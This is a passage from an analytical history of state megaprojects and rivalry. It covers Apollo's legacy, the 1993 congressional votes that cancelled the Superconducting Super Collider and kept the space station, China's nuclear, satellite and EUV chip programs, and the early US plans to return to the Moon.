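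Victory had its clearest effect on NASA's later plans and budget. By the end of 1970 NASA had cancelled the last three planned landings, although it had already paid for most of the hardware and dropping the final two saved only about $40 million. Budgets were tight, and the near-disaster on Apollo 13 that April had shown the risk, but a government that still wanted something from the Moon would hardly have given up two flights to save so little. NASA had also asked President Nixon for a large space station and eventual missions to Mars. He replied that space spending must take its place "within a rigorous system of national priorities" and no longer proceed in separate leaps. NASA's annual budget soon fell below $3.5 billion.

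The deadline had also shaped the hardware. NASA chose the Saturn V and the small lander because they offered the best chance of reaching the Moon by 1970, and nobody had considered what other uses they might have. One Saturn V launched the Skylab space station in 1973, and a leftover Apollo ship docked with a Soviet one in 1975. The rocket was too expensive for any other mission Nixon or Congress would approve, and the remaining ones went to museums. Logsdon concludes that Apollo's effect on the American space program was on balance negative, because NASA had to start over with the shuttle in 1972. That judgment is right only if a slower program would have led further. Eisenhower's planners had hoped to reach the Moon in the early 1970s, but he never approved the attempt, and a program with less money might not have reached the Moon at all.

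The agency itself survived because of where it had placed its sites in 1961. The private citizens Johnson consulted that April included George Brown, a Houston builder and political ally. Albert Thomas, the Houston congressman who controlled NASA's appropriations in the House, let Webb know that he and Brown wanted the local university to take part. In September NASA announced that its new center for human spaceflight would go to Houston. Other sites went to Florida, Louisiana and Mississippi. After the landing, no president needed the space program for a race, but the employees, contractors and politicians in these places supported it.

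NASA's existence was easier to protect than its ambitions. The agency spent $3.8 billion in fiscal 1970, against the $2.3 billion Eisenhower's planners had projected for that year. Inflation accounted for less than half of the difference. In an interview quoted in *The Space Shuttle Decision*, von Braun said that Apollo had spoiled his colleagues. He thought they believed they were entitled to "this kind of a thing forever", and that some were waiting for another president to offer them another planet.

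## A collider and a space station before Congress in 1993

In June 1993 the House of Representatives voted on whether to continue two expensive science projects. On 23 June it voted 216 to 215 to keep NASA's planned space station. The next day it voted 280 to 150 to end the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator under construction in Texas, and Congress cancelled the collider in October. Both projects had begun under President Reagan, and the Soviet Union had since dissolved.

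The collider and the space station are only a rough test of what happens to a megaproject when the enemy disappears, because the collider's advocates had mostly cited rivalry with Europe rather than with the Soviet Union.

### An American answer to Europe

An accelerator drives particles close to the speed of light and smashes them together. Higher-energy collisions can produce heavier new particles. In 1959, physicists from both sides of the Cold War began discussing a single large accelerator that they would share. Kolb and Hoddeson (1992), in *The Mirage of the World Accelerator for World Peace*, describe more than two decades of these talks, which political crises repeatedly interrupted. In 1979 an international workshop agreed on the basic specification, two beams of protons at 20 trillion electron volts (TeV) each. But the participants never agreed on how to fund or govern the machine,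 and meanwhile each region built its own accelerators.

Then, in 1983, Europe pulled ahead. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, announced the discovery of the W particle, which theorists had predicted, in January and of a second predicted particle in June. In remarks published that May as *Let's be frank about US science*, Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, told American physicists that they had squandered their lead on a "pork barrel squabble" and had no choice but to try to regain it. He added that CERN hoped to draw Japanese researchers and money away from American laboratories. In July an advisory panel recommended an American collider with beams of up to 20 TeV.

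Foreign physicists who had worked on the shared machine felt that the Americans had taken it over. The Americans replied that the shared machine was meant to be one no region could afford alone, and the United States apparently could afford this one.

Reagan approved the collider in January 1987. In Rose Garden remarks the following year, published by the Reagan Library, he called it "a visible symbol of our nation's determination to stay out front" in global competition. President Bush was still asking for the country to "remain out front" in his *Remarks on the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992), six months after the Soviet Union dissolved. Voice Media Group's *How Texas Came Within an Atom's Breadth of Discovering the God Particle* reports that the official who briefed Reagan in 1987 mentioned that the Soviets were gaining ground, but that the leader to catch was Europe. This was a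 rivalry among allies over prestige and industry, and it involved no danger.

The Cold War may also have supported the collider indirectly. In *Good-bye to the SSC* (1995), the historian Daniel Kevles argues that Washington had paid for particle physics since 1945 partly as insurance. Research with no obvious use had led to the atomic bomb, and if physicists made a comparable discovery, the United States wanted to know about it before the Soviet Union did. On this view, support for the collider depended on rivalry with the Soviet Union, even though its advocates talked about competition with Europe.

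### The price and the missing partners

The estimated cost rose at every stage. The figures below are not fully comparable because they use different price years and exclude different costs.

| Date | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| July 1983 | Under $2 billion | Advisory panel, in 1983 dollars |
| January 1987 | $4.4 billion | Energy Department, when Reagan approved the project |
| 1989 | $5.9 billion | The total that Congress accepted when it voted to build |
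| January 1991 | $8.25 billion | Energy Department, after changes to the design |
| May 1993 | Over $11 billion | General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditor that works for Congress |

In *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion*, Victor Rezendes (1993) of the GAO explained to a House subcommittee why the estimate had last risen, from $8.25 billion to $11 billion. The Energy Department had left out about $1.2 billion of costs that it expected others to cover or charged to other accounts, including about $543 million for the detectors that would record the collisions. President Clinton's proposal to reduce annual spending by extending construction by three years added at least $1.6 billion. Together, these two items account for the whole increase. More than half of the increase that opponents cited against the collider in 1993 therefore came from a proposal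 by an administration that said it supported the project.

The project also faced ordinary overruns. The contractor, a consortium of research universities, had found possible increases of $2 billion and thought $600 million of that likely, with more than 80 percent of the project still to build. The Energy Department had some warning. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that an internal estimate had already reached $11.8 billion in the autumn of 1990.

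Rivalry helped keep the collider large. In late 1989 the designers found that they needed roughly $2 billion more to be confident of reaching the planned rate of collisions. Wolfgang Panofsky, the founding director of Stanford's accelerator laboratory, proposed saving several hundred million dollars by lowering the collision energy from 40 TeV to 35. Nearly everyone else refused. Riordan (2016), a physicist and historian who had worked in the contractor's Washington office, argues that the 40 TeV figure was mainly a political choice, because a 20 TeV machine would have been too close to what CERN could eventually build in a tunnel it was already constructing. But the international workshop had picked the same energy in 1979, for a machine meant to be shared internationally, so the political motive better explains why the Americans would not lower the figure than where it came from. They also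 had a scientific reason to hold out, because nobody knew the mass of the Higgs boson, the particle they most wanted to find.

The choice of site also added to the cost. In 1988 the Energy Department chose Waxahachie, Texas, over a site beside Fermilab, the existing accelerator laboratory in Illinois. Texas had promised $1 billion toward the project. In *Tunnel Visions* (2015), their history of the collider, Riordan, Lillian Hoddeson and Adrienne Kolb estimate that starting a new laboratory added about $2 billion.

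The White House budget office had insisted that a third of the collider's funding come from outside the federal government. With $1 billion from Texas, that left $1.7 billion to find abroad. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Urged to Fully Fund Super Collider*, Washington first asked Japan alone for $2 billion, and Japan never formally agreed. The Europeans were planning their own machine. GAO's *Foreign Contributions to the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992) reports that about $15 million had been received by the autumn of 1992, in pledges, labor and materials from India, China and Russia, a former enemy.

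Riordan blames much of this failure on what he calls the project's founding rhetoric. Reagan's officials had presented the collider as a way to restore American leadership, and foreign governments saw little reason to pay for a junior place in it. Keyworth had seen the problem early, and by 1985, Physics Today reported, he was telling Congress that the collider should be "a truly International project". Kevles notes that members of Congress wanted foreign money but did not want to give up jobs or control of the technology in return.

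The last chance of a large contribution came in early 1993. The new energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, circulated a draft letter from Clinton asking Japan's prime minister for $1 billion. White House aides replied in March that the National Security Council strongly objected, because the letter might suggest that Washington cared more about the collider than about Japanese help elsewhere, such as aid to Russia. Riordan found these replies in Clinton's presidential library more than twenty years later. Clinton never sent the letter. Russia's weakness had become a more urgent foreign policy concern than American leadership in physics, and the same concern would soon help the space station.

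### The station and its enemy

The station's Cold War origin is easier to see. Soviet crews had lived on orbiting stations, on and off, since 1971, while the United States had not had a crew on one since astronauts left Skylab in 1974. Reagan announced the American station in January 1984 and invited friendly countries to join. Canada, Japan and a group of European countries signed agreements in 1988, the year Reagan named it Freedom, but the Soviet Union was not included. NASA also had its own reasons to build the station. It had wanted a large one since the end of Apollo, and its space shuttle now needed a destination.

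The space station was first estimated to cost $8 billion to develop, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Space Station by 1 Vote* (1993). NASA scaled back the design several times, but the estimate still rose to more than $35 billion, though that figure also covered assembly with a series of shuttle flights. By June 1993, Congress had appropriated about $9 billion, and no part of the station was in orbit. That February, Clinton had ordered NASA to find a version that would cost at most $9 billion over the next five years, down from $14.4 billion. Even the cheapest design exceeded that limit, but he went ahead with a smaller station.

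A skeptic could see the two projects as about equal in merit. In *When big was beautiful*, a 1992 essay on the big science projects of the Reagan years, Nicholas Wade thought the station would do little except make work for hungry defense contractors.

### The votes

| Vote | Collider | Station |
|---|---|---|
| House, summer 1992 | 232–181 to end it | 237–181 to keep it |
| House, 23 and 24 June 1993 | 280–150 to end it | 216–215 to keep it |
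| House, 28 June 1993 | No vote | 220–196 to keep it |
| Senate, September 1993 | 57–42 to keep it | 59–40 to keep it |
| House, 19 October 1993 | 282–143 to end it | No vote |
| House, 29 June 1994 | Already cancelled | 278–155 to keep it |

In 1992 the House voted to end the collider, but the Senate rescued it. Senator J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana led a second rescue attempt in September 1993. He chaired the subcommittee that controlled the project's money, and his state expected a factory for the collider's magnets. This time the House refused to give way, and on 21 October negotiators from the two chambers agreed to use that year's $640 million to close the project down. By then the government had spent about $2 billion and crews had dug almost 15 miles of a planned 54-mile tunnel, according to Riordan and *It's Over* (1993), a bulletin of the American Institute of Physics.

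Congress kept the space station and cancelled the collider, but House support for the two projects fell by similar amounts between 1992 and June 1993. The station's share of the vote fell from 57 percent to 50, and the collider's fell from 44 percent to 35. The station had started 13 points ahead, and its lead grew only slightly, to 15 points. In the Senate, the two projects had nearly equal support.

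Most of the station's advantage over the collider predated 1993, which weakens explanations that rely on what was new that year. Clinton took office that January along with more than 110 new House members, many of whom had promised to cut spending. Their arrival may well have reduced support for both projects. The new members voted against the collider in October by almost three to one, but according to Kevles, returning members also voted against it, by 200 to 111.

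### Why the House kept the station

Kevles makes the fullest case that the end of the Cold War led Congress to cancel the collider. He argues that Congress will spend freely on high national purposes, and that physics lost its claim to serve one when the Soviet Union fell. Dave Durenberger, a Minnesota Republican, made a similar argument in the Senate. He said he would have been willing to continue if the country were in a scientific contest with a power like the former Soviet Union and the collider would improve national security, but "we face no such threat". Members of both chambers also cited GAO's *Super Collider* (1993), which Senator John Warner had requested. It found that the machine would bring no direct national security benefits.

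The collider had no military value in 1987 either, when it was popular, but this had since begun to count against it. In 1989, with the Soviet Union still intact, the House voted 331 to 92 to proceed with construction, a majority of 78 percent. Three years later only 44 percent supported the project. The timing fits Kevles's account, but during the same three years the estimate rose by more than $2 billion, the economy went into recession, the foreign money failed to arrive, and a 1990 budget law capped the pool of money that paid for research. The fall of the Soviet Union may have helped the collider's opponents a great deal, or it may only have coincided with the changes that did.

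The station had also lost its Soviet rival, and its survival is the strongest evidence that a project can outlast such a loss. Its supporters kept using the language of rivalry. In June 1993 they argued that the station's science mattered less than keeping the United States preeminent in space. A year earlier one of them, Mary Rose Oakar of Ohio, had warned that "Japan and France are waiting in the wings" (Los Angeles Times, 1992). Paul Kanjorski, an opponent, countered in the 1993 debate that the Soviet Union had been first in space and was "no more" (AIP, *Excerpts from House Debate on Space Station Appropriations*, 1993).

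Concern about the deficit explains why both projects did so badly in the votes. After the June vote, the journal *Science* polled House members who had turned against the collider since 1992. *A senate victory would turn the tide after house defeat* reported that most of them saw their vote as an attack on the deficit and still approved of the project. Politicians have every reason to describe an unpopular cut this way, so their answers should be discounted somewhat. More importantly, a wish to save money cannot explain why at least 66 members voted to keep the station, the more expensive project, on Wednesday but did not vote to keep the collider on Thursday.

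Poor management has a similar weakness as an explanation. The collider's contractor had never run anything so large. It gave low priority to its cost-tracking system, produced the first monthly report only in December 1992, and still had unreliable figures the following June. Established physicists were reluctant to move to Texas, so the laboratory hired engineers from the defense industry, who clashed with the physicists over how to run the project. Riordan thinks that two experienced managers had the work under better control by 1993, too late to repair the project's reputation in Washington. These problems hurt the collider, but the station had overrun its estimate by far more money, and Clinton had just endorsed an expert panel's call to cut its managers by 30 percent and put one main contractor in charge instead of three. In a later discussion reported by the American Physical Society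 (APS), a participant said that other large physics projects had doubled in cost during design and still got the money to finish.

The cost of CERN's rival machine, the Large Hadron Collider, also rose well above its estimate, from 2.8 billion Swiss francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009. Physicists used the machine to find the Higgs boson in 2012. Riordan attributes its survival partly to its management and partly to CERN's council, which represents the member governments and settles such problems without an annual vote on whether to continue. His main conclusion is that the American collider was too large for one country to pursue. His earlier article, *The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider* (Riordan, 2000), emphasized the end of the Cold War. The two views are compatible, since a government is more likely to pay for an oversized project alone when it is competing with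 an enemy.

The distribution of jobs distinguishes the projects better. Most of the collider's procurement money went to five states, with Texas taking the largest share. Sherwood Boehlert, the New York Republican who led the opposition, said that the supporters came "from Texas, Texas, Texas, Texas, and Louisiana, and maybe someone from California". The station had contracts in a majority of congressional districts, according to David Obey, who disliked it and called it a flying pork machine. Some of those contracts were tiny, and Charles Schumer of New York told the House that the station provided 153 jobs in his state as a reason to vote against it. Larger contracts didn't guarantee support either. More than 4,000 Californians worked on the station, but 18 of the state's 52 representatives voted to kill it. Still, the wide spread of contracts gave the station more potential supporters.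 It had also used over four times as much money as the collider, which made stopping it more embarrassing.

Supporters of both projects also argued that the projects would employ people from the shrinking defense industry. Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, told the House that the Cold War was over and that the engineers who had helped to win it now had mortgages to pay. The end of the rivalry thus gave both the space station and the collider a new constituency.

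Some scientists opposed the collider. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate who studied solid materials, told Congress that fields like his had produced far more practical benefits per dollar. Others objected when officials credited accelerators with making medical scanners possible. Once the 1990 law had capped domestic spending, money for the collider threatened funding for other laboratories, and physicists who had kept quiet in better years testified against it. Their testimony gave members of Congress who wanted to cut spending a respectable reason to oppose the project. The station was less vulnerable to such complaints because its backers had never justified it mainly by its science.

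The new president, Bill Clinton, endorsed both projects but worked much harder for the station. On the day of the June vote, Vice President Al Gore went to the Capitol, and NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, made more than 100 telephone calls to undecided members in 36 hours. Kevles considers Clinton far less active for the collider than Bush had been. By the collider's final vote in October, the White House was busy with health care and a trade agreement, as AIP's *Back to the Precipice* (1993) observed. The station survived by one vote in June, so lobbying probably did save it, as did anything else that changed a single member's vote. Lobbying was unlikely to win the 65 votes the collider lacked, and the White House may have been putting its effort where it could succeed.

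With only two projects and at least half a dozen differences between them, several explanations fit equally well, and we cannot tell which difference decided the matter. The causes also affected one another. Defense cuts supplied the engineers whose methods the physicists resented, Clinton's response to the deficit raised the collider's total cost, and the missing foreign money left taxpayers with a bigger bill. The spread of jobs and the money already spent seem to best explain the gap between the projects, because both were in place by 1992, when the gap first appeared. The end of the Cold War better explains why neither project was safe.

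### Russia joins the station

The station's position changed again after the summer of 1993 because of Russia, the United States' former enemy. The Soviet collapse had left Russia with an experienced space industry that it could barely pay, and American officials worried that underpaid rocket engineers would sell their knowledge to countries trying to build missiles. The two governments were already in a dispute over a Russian contract to supply India with rocket engines and the technology to make them. Washington regarded the sale as a breach of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among governments to restrict exports of missile technology, and had imposed sanctions on the Russian and Indian agencies involved.

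The two governments settled these matters together. In July 1993 Russia agreed to withhold the production technology from India. In September Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, signed a statement on building a joint station, and Russia committed to following the export rules. NASA agreed to pay the Russian space agency $400 million over several years for flights to Russia's existing station, Mir, and for other joint work. In December the Western partners formally invited Russia to join, and the project became the International Space Station.

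The station now gave Russian engineers paid civilian work and Moscow a reason to keep its promise on exports. It also gave Clinton a visible way to support a friendly Russian government. NASA benefited too, because the Russians had years of experience with long flights and could supply modules and spacecraft.

The dates limit how much this can explain. Russian and American officials were discussing cooperation by the spring of 1993, but they reached the agreement more than two months after the station survived the June House vote by one vote. The agreement was in place for the Senate vote in September 1993 and the House vote in June 1994, when the station won by 123 votes. That second House vote is more informative than the comparison with the collider, because the station gained 62 votes while the project, the president and nearly all of the House members stayed the same. AIP's *House Votes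 to Approve Space Station Funding by Huge Margin* (1994) lists the redesign, the lower cost and the agreement with Russia as key factors, and also credits an intensive effort by the White House and NASA. Some members may also have felt less need to prove that they could cut something after killing the collider. The agreement probably mattered a good deal, but nobody can say how many votes it brought.

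A project can outlive the rivalry that justified it by acquiring another purpose. The collider's supporters had tried to give it one by citing industrial benefits and foreign partners. The station's managers succeeded partly because a station is more useful for diplomacy than a physics experiment. They could divide it into modules, have another country's factories build some of them, and film astronauts from both countries on board.

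The new purpose still concerned security, however. Americans had worried about what the Soviet Union might achieve in space, and now they worried about what a weak Russia might sell. The station is therefore poor evidence that a megaproject can keep its priority without any external danger.

The station also may not have served its new purpose well. The money went mainly to a few large enterprises, and American officials continued to accuse Russian organizations of helping Iran build missiles. In 2000, with the first modules already in orbit, Congress restricted NASA's payments to Russia for the station until the president could certify that such help had stopped. Congress granted an exception in 2005 because NASA needed Russian spacecraft to carry its astronauts after the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

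## China's bomb, satellite and chip programs

China built nuclear weapons when it was far poorer than the United States or the Soviet Union, and kept the work going through a famine and a decade of political upheaval. Chinese officials call the effort "Two Bombs, One Satellite". The name covers nuclear weapons, the missiles to carry them (the Chinese word for "bomb" here can also mean a missile), and a satellite launched in 1970. More recently, after the United States restricted what China could buy, the government mobilized thousands of engineers to make advanced computer chips.

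### The decision of January 1955

Mao Zedong called the atomic bomb a "paper tiger" in August 1946, but his security chief then began recruiting Chinese scientists abroad who knew about rockets and nuclear energy. According to *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012), Mao asked Khrushchev for help with nuclear weapons in October 1954. Khrushchev offered only a small research reactor, saying that China could rely on Soviet protection and should spend its money on the economy.

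By then China was in a confrontation with the United States. On 3 September 1954 its artillery had begun heavily shelling Jinmen, an offshore island still held by the Nationalists, whom the Communists had defeated in 1949. Nine days later the American Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended a nuclear attack on China, but President Eisenhower refused to consider it. On 15 January 1955 the Chinese leadership approved a nuclear weapons program.

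Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, considers the Taiwan Strait crisis central to Mao's decision. In April 1956 Mao told his colleagues that China needed the bomb "if we don't want to be bullied". But Kulacki (2020), in *The Taiwan Strait Crisis 1954-58*, dates Eisenhower's public threat of nuclear strikes to March 1955, two months after the program began. Mao already had reason to worry, because in November 1950, with Chinese troops fighting in Korea, President Truman had said the United States was considering using the atomic bomb there.

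The leaders held the January meeting to hear about uranium that geologists had found in China. Mao told them that they would have to take up nuclear weapons sooner or later, and that with Soviet help they were bound to succeed. Chansoria (2013) suggests that Mao's circle might have chosen the bomb even without the crises of the 1950s, because of beliefs it already held when it took power. The recruiting in 1946 supports that view. Fear of the United States probably explains some of the urgency in 1955, but the uranium discovery and the Soviet help came within the same few months, and no evidence separates these influences.

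### Losing Soviet help

Khrushchev became more generous in 1957, after Mao backed him against rivals in Moscow. That October the Soviet Union agreed to help China build a complete nuclear industry and to supply a teaching model of an atomic bomb, with blueprints. By June 1959 the model had been in sealed railway cars under Soviet guard for months. That month Soviet leaders wrote that they would hold it back, because Western governments might find out and abandon talks on a nuclear test ban. Shen and Xia think Khrushchev's main reason was that Mao had resumed the shelling of Jinmen in 1958 without consulting him.

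The last Soviet nuclear specialists left China in August 1960. Only nine of the 30 industrial projects Moscow had promised were complete, and another nine had to shut down for lack of equipment and materials.

The Chinese named their first bomb "596", after the year and month of the Soviet letter. In July 1960 Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw weapons research, wrote to Mao that the Soviet "stranglehold" on key technology was infuriating but might push China to develop its own. Mao told a party meeting that Soviet technology would have been a hard debt to repay. Leaders who had just lost their supplier would probably say such things whatever they felt, but their later decisions were consistent with these statements. Shen and Xia conclude that the withdrawal may have slowed the program considerably while strengthening Mao's determination. The withdrawal also made the Soviet promise to retaliate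 on China's behalf harder to trust.

China had been building two production lines for bomb fuel, as the United States had done at Oak Ridge and Hanford. According to an official Chinese history translated in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Selections From 'China Today'* (1988), the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was nearly finished when the Soviets left, but workers on the plutonium reactor had only dug the pit and poured the concrete base. China lacked the resources for a crash program on both lines, so the ministry in charge paused work on plutonium and concentrated on Lanzhou, where the Soviets had left more in place.

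### Famine and the argument of 1961

The Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialize rapidly, caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people between 1959 and 1961. The nuclear sites also ran short of grain and had to compete for it with other claimants, which no American megaproject had to do. The China scholars Teiwes and Sun report that in 1960 Premier Zhou Enlai asked the party leader of Anhui to send grain to these sites and to Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin, although the famine was also severe in Anhui.

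In the summer of 1961 China's leaders argued over whether to continue the bomb and missile programs. Nie recalled in his memoirs that some officials wanted to halt them because they cost too much, and to put the money into the economy and conventional arms. Nie wanted to continue, and so did Foreign Minister Chen Yi, who said that China should build the weapons even if people had to pawn their trousers. Mao sided with them. Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, suggested checking the condition of the nuclear industry before deciding. A general inspected it that autumn and reported that a test in 1964 was possible if the rest of the government cooperated, which gave the leaders an estimate of feasibility before they committed more resources. Nie's account may favor his own side, since he had won the argument.

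On 16 July 1961, when China had little to spare, the Central Committee ordered that the nuclear ministry receive 86 senior scientific and technical staff, 14 factory and mine directors and party secretaries, and 78 other officials, all by October. The order, which Shen and Xia reproduce, also gave the ministry a team of skilled miners and the use of a Beijing hospital and a sanatorium that belonged to the trade unions. All the ministry's freight was to travel as military transport. The order went further than the Manhattan Project's priority ratings because it took people and buildings away from other ministries.

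In November 1962 the leadership created a special committee to speed up the first nuclear test. Zhang (2024), in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*, lists its members as Zhou Enlai, seven vice premiers and seven ministers. Officials could therefore report a shortage in one ministry directly to the people able to fix it. The Soviet lunar program had no comparable committee, and its chief designers appealed to competing patrons.

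### From the atomic bomb to the satellite

The Lanzhou plant produced its first highly enriched uranium in January 1964. That September Zhou's committee debated whether to test in the autumn or wait until spring, and took the question to Mao. According to ThePrint's *The story of how China tested its first nuclear bomb*, an excerpt from a book by the political scientist Taylor Fravel, Mao replied, "since it will scare people, let's do it earlier". China exploded the bomb on 16 October. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb and, according to Burr, were surprised when samples showed uranium.

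President Kennedy had supported planning for an attack on China's nuclear facilities, though the American government had decided against one by the time of the test. China's nuclear program therefore increased the threat that helped to justify it.

Prestige also affected the timetable for the hydrogen bomb. When a minister told Zhou in November 1964 that it would take three to five years, Zhou said five was too many. The ministry then chose 1968 as its target. The minister explained that this would make China the fastest nuclear power to go from a first atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb.

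The scientists first studied a Soviet design that alternated layers of fission and fusion fuel, and found after about a year that it would not lead to a true hydrogen bomb. They searched two decades of American and Soviet newspapers for hints and found one sentence, which credited Edward Teller with a "brilliant idea" but did not explain it. In the autumn of 1965, a group went to Shanghai to use a computer. A programmer entered the wrong figure for the fusion fuel, and the computer calculated a yield of three megatons. The mistake suggested to the group that the fuel had to be much denser. The physicist Yu Min, who had been assigned to improve the older type of bomb, worked out how to compress the fuel with the energy of an atomic explosion.

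China tested a reduced version of its hydrogen bomb on 28 December 1966 and a full-scale one on 17 June 1967, ahead of the 1968 target. The first test came 26 months after China's first atomic bomb, while the United States had needed more than seven years. Pressure from Zhou and Mao brought two research groups together and kept them on the problem, but it does not explain the whole difference. The Chinese already knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible, and Soviet specialists had helped set up the industry that made the bomb's materials.

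In his letter of July 1960, Nie had also predicted that China could reach space after ten years of quiet work. China launched its first satellite on 24 April 1970, on a rocket derived from a ballistic missile. The satellite weighed 381 pounds, more than twice as much as Sputnik, and broadcast a song in praise of Mao. Much of the expensive work had gone into missiles that China wanted anyway, so the satellite is weak evidence that Chinese leaders would pay for prestige alone.

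### The Cultural Revolution

In May 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, a campaign against supposed enemies within the party that set students, workers and officials against one another. The hydrogen bomb program was partly protected because the deputy minister Liu Xiyao had quickly adopted Yu's design in December 1965, keeping the older type as a backup. Yu later said that a slower decision would have left the program exposed to the turmoil. Design work still fell behind schedule in 1966.

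*China's Nuclear Programme* attributes the program's success to steady party support, efficient organization, and protection by the Central Committee and the army from Mao's interventions. This explanation fits the bomb better than the rest of the nuclear effort. Builders started on a land-based test reactor for a nuclear submarine in September 1965, but two years later they had finished only the earthworks for its main building and none of the 14 main laboratories. In August 1967 the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces, sent a letter urging everyone involved to cooperate. In July 1968 Mao, who had begun the disruption that delayed the work, had to order the army to help with construction. The reactor was ready for testing in the spring of 1970.

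Protection came too late for some scientists. Yao Tongbin, who ran the missile program's materials institute, died in June 1968 after members of a rival faction beat him. Zhou then had officials draw up a list of scientists to protect. Zhao Jiuzhang, who had led the early planning for the satellite, killed himself that October.

The American and Chinese programs were therefore vulnerable in different ways. NASA had to win its funding in public every year, but it could count on support from contractors and from members of Congress whose districts or states had NASA facilities. No legislature could cut the Chinese program's budget, but the program depended on a few leaders staying in power and agreeing with one another. When a faction attacked a laboratory, the scientists had almost nobody else to turn to. Roosevelt's secret funding of the atomic bomb was closer to the Chinese arrangement,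 though he had far more to spend and no comparable conflict inside his government.

### Chips and the American controls

Chipmakers use light to print circuits on silicon, a process called lithography. The most advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, at about $250 million each. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which prints coarser circuits.

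In October 2022 the United States imposed broad controls on the sale to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Until then Chinese chipmakers had a commercial reason to neglect domestic suppliers, because foreign machines were better. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, ordered an EUV lithography machine from ASML in 2018 and never received it. As the restrictions spread, factories had reason to use inferior Chinese machines in place of foreign ones they could not get. The controls therefore gave company managers a reason to support self-reliance even if they did not care about it as a national goal.

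According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), a team in Shenzhen completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. It fills nearly an entire factory floor. The electronics company Huawei coordinates a network of firms and state institutes with thousands of engineers, and former ASML engineers did much of the crucial work. Recruits received identity cards with false names. Some Huawei staff sleep at work and are not allowed to go home during the week. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from older lithography machines while cameras film their desks.

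People familiar with China's chip effort, speaking anonymously, compared it to the Manhattan Project. The comparison fits the secrecy and the government's direction of the work. The Soviet atomic bomb is a closer precedent, because the Chinese engineers are trying to reproduce something they know works. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips. The Chinese government wants working chips from its prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

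At the end of 2025 the machine could generate EUV light but had made no working chips. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reported the same in August 2026. In October a Shanghai start-up showed an EUV light source with an output of 15 watts, compared with at least 250 watts in ASML's production machines. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts the source three to five years from mass production. The Shenzhen team has struggled to obtain mirrors as precise as those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) still described China as far behind in October.

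Progress with the older technology is more solid. China began producing its own immersion machines, the most capable type of DUV machine, in 2026, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). James puts China's output at about five lithography machines a year, against 130 for ASML. Reuters reported that China provided roughly 16 percent of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026, much of it from DUV machines that Chinese factories are still allowed to buy.

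### Did the controls cause the effort?

The order of events rules out the simplest version of the claim, that the controls of 2022 started the project.

| Year | Chinese effort | Foreign restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | First national chip fund, about 139 billion yuan | Long-standing limits on the most advanced tools |
| 2015 | Made in China 2025 | No major change |
| 2018 | SMIC orders an EUV machine | Washington begins pressing the Dutch to block EUV sales |
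| 2019 | Recruitment drive for chip experts abroad; second fund, about 204 billion yuan | Washington restricts sales to Huawei |
| 2022 | EUV project already under way | Broad American controls |
| 2024 | Third fund, about 344 billion yuan | Controls continue |
| 2025 | EUV prototype completed | Controls continue |

Made in China 2025, an industrial plan to reduce dependence on foreign technology, aimed for domestic firms to supply 40 percent of core components and materials by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. China had also worked on EUV before the restrictions tightened. A state research project on key EUV technologies, led by an optics institute in Changchun, finished in 2017. The same institute later helped get the Shenzhen prototype running.

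American pressure from 2018 onward is a more plausible cause of the change in scale. Reuters describes the prototype as the product of a six-year government initiative, which would have begun around 2019. That year Washington restricted sales to Huawei, and China began offering chip experts abroad signing bonuses of $420,000 or more. SMIC's order suggests that as late as 2018 Chinese industry expected to buy EUV machines rather than need its own. If its factories could have bought the machine, the government would probably have had little reason to hide engineers under false names to copy it, though it might still have expanded the effort as its earlier targets slipped.

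The chip funds also grew before 2022. The second was 47 percent larger than the first, and the third was 69 percent larger than the second. The funds pay for much more than lithography, so their growth is only a rough sign that the later controls further raised the priority of chipmaking.

Soviet leaders in 1959 and American officials sixty years later withheld technology from existing Chinese programs, and both times Chinese leaders responded by committing more to them. But export restrictions also slowed China's progress for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips, according to people who spoke to Reuters. Withholding technology can delay a rival's project while raising its priority, and whether the delay is worth it depends on how long it lasts.

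Relaxing the controls may not reverse the effect. In 2025 the United States let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a less powerful AI chip designed to comply with the rules, but Chinese regulators urged companies not to buy it, citing security risks. By then they also had domestic chipmakers to protect, and they knew that Washington could stop the sales again.

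## The return to the Moon and the comparison with China

Three presidents since Apollo have proposed sending Americans back to the Moon. The plans of 1989 and 2004 began without a race and failed. The third plan became the Artemis program, and American officials have presented it as a race with China since 2019. If naming a rival is enough to make a project a political priority, NASA's budget should have grown substantially since then.

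### The plans of 1989 and 2004

On 20 July 1989, twenty years after the first landing, President George H. W. Bush proposed a permanent return to the Moon and then a journey to Mars. NASA's planners expected this to cost roughly $500 billion over two to three decades. Congress refused nearly all the money Bush requested to start it, and the Clinton administration dropped the plan. The Cold War was ending, but the plan might have failed because of its price even if the Cold War had continued. Congress was still willing to fund space programs in general, since NASA's budget grew by a fifth after inflation between 1989 and 1991.

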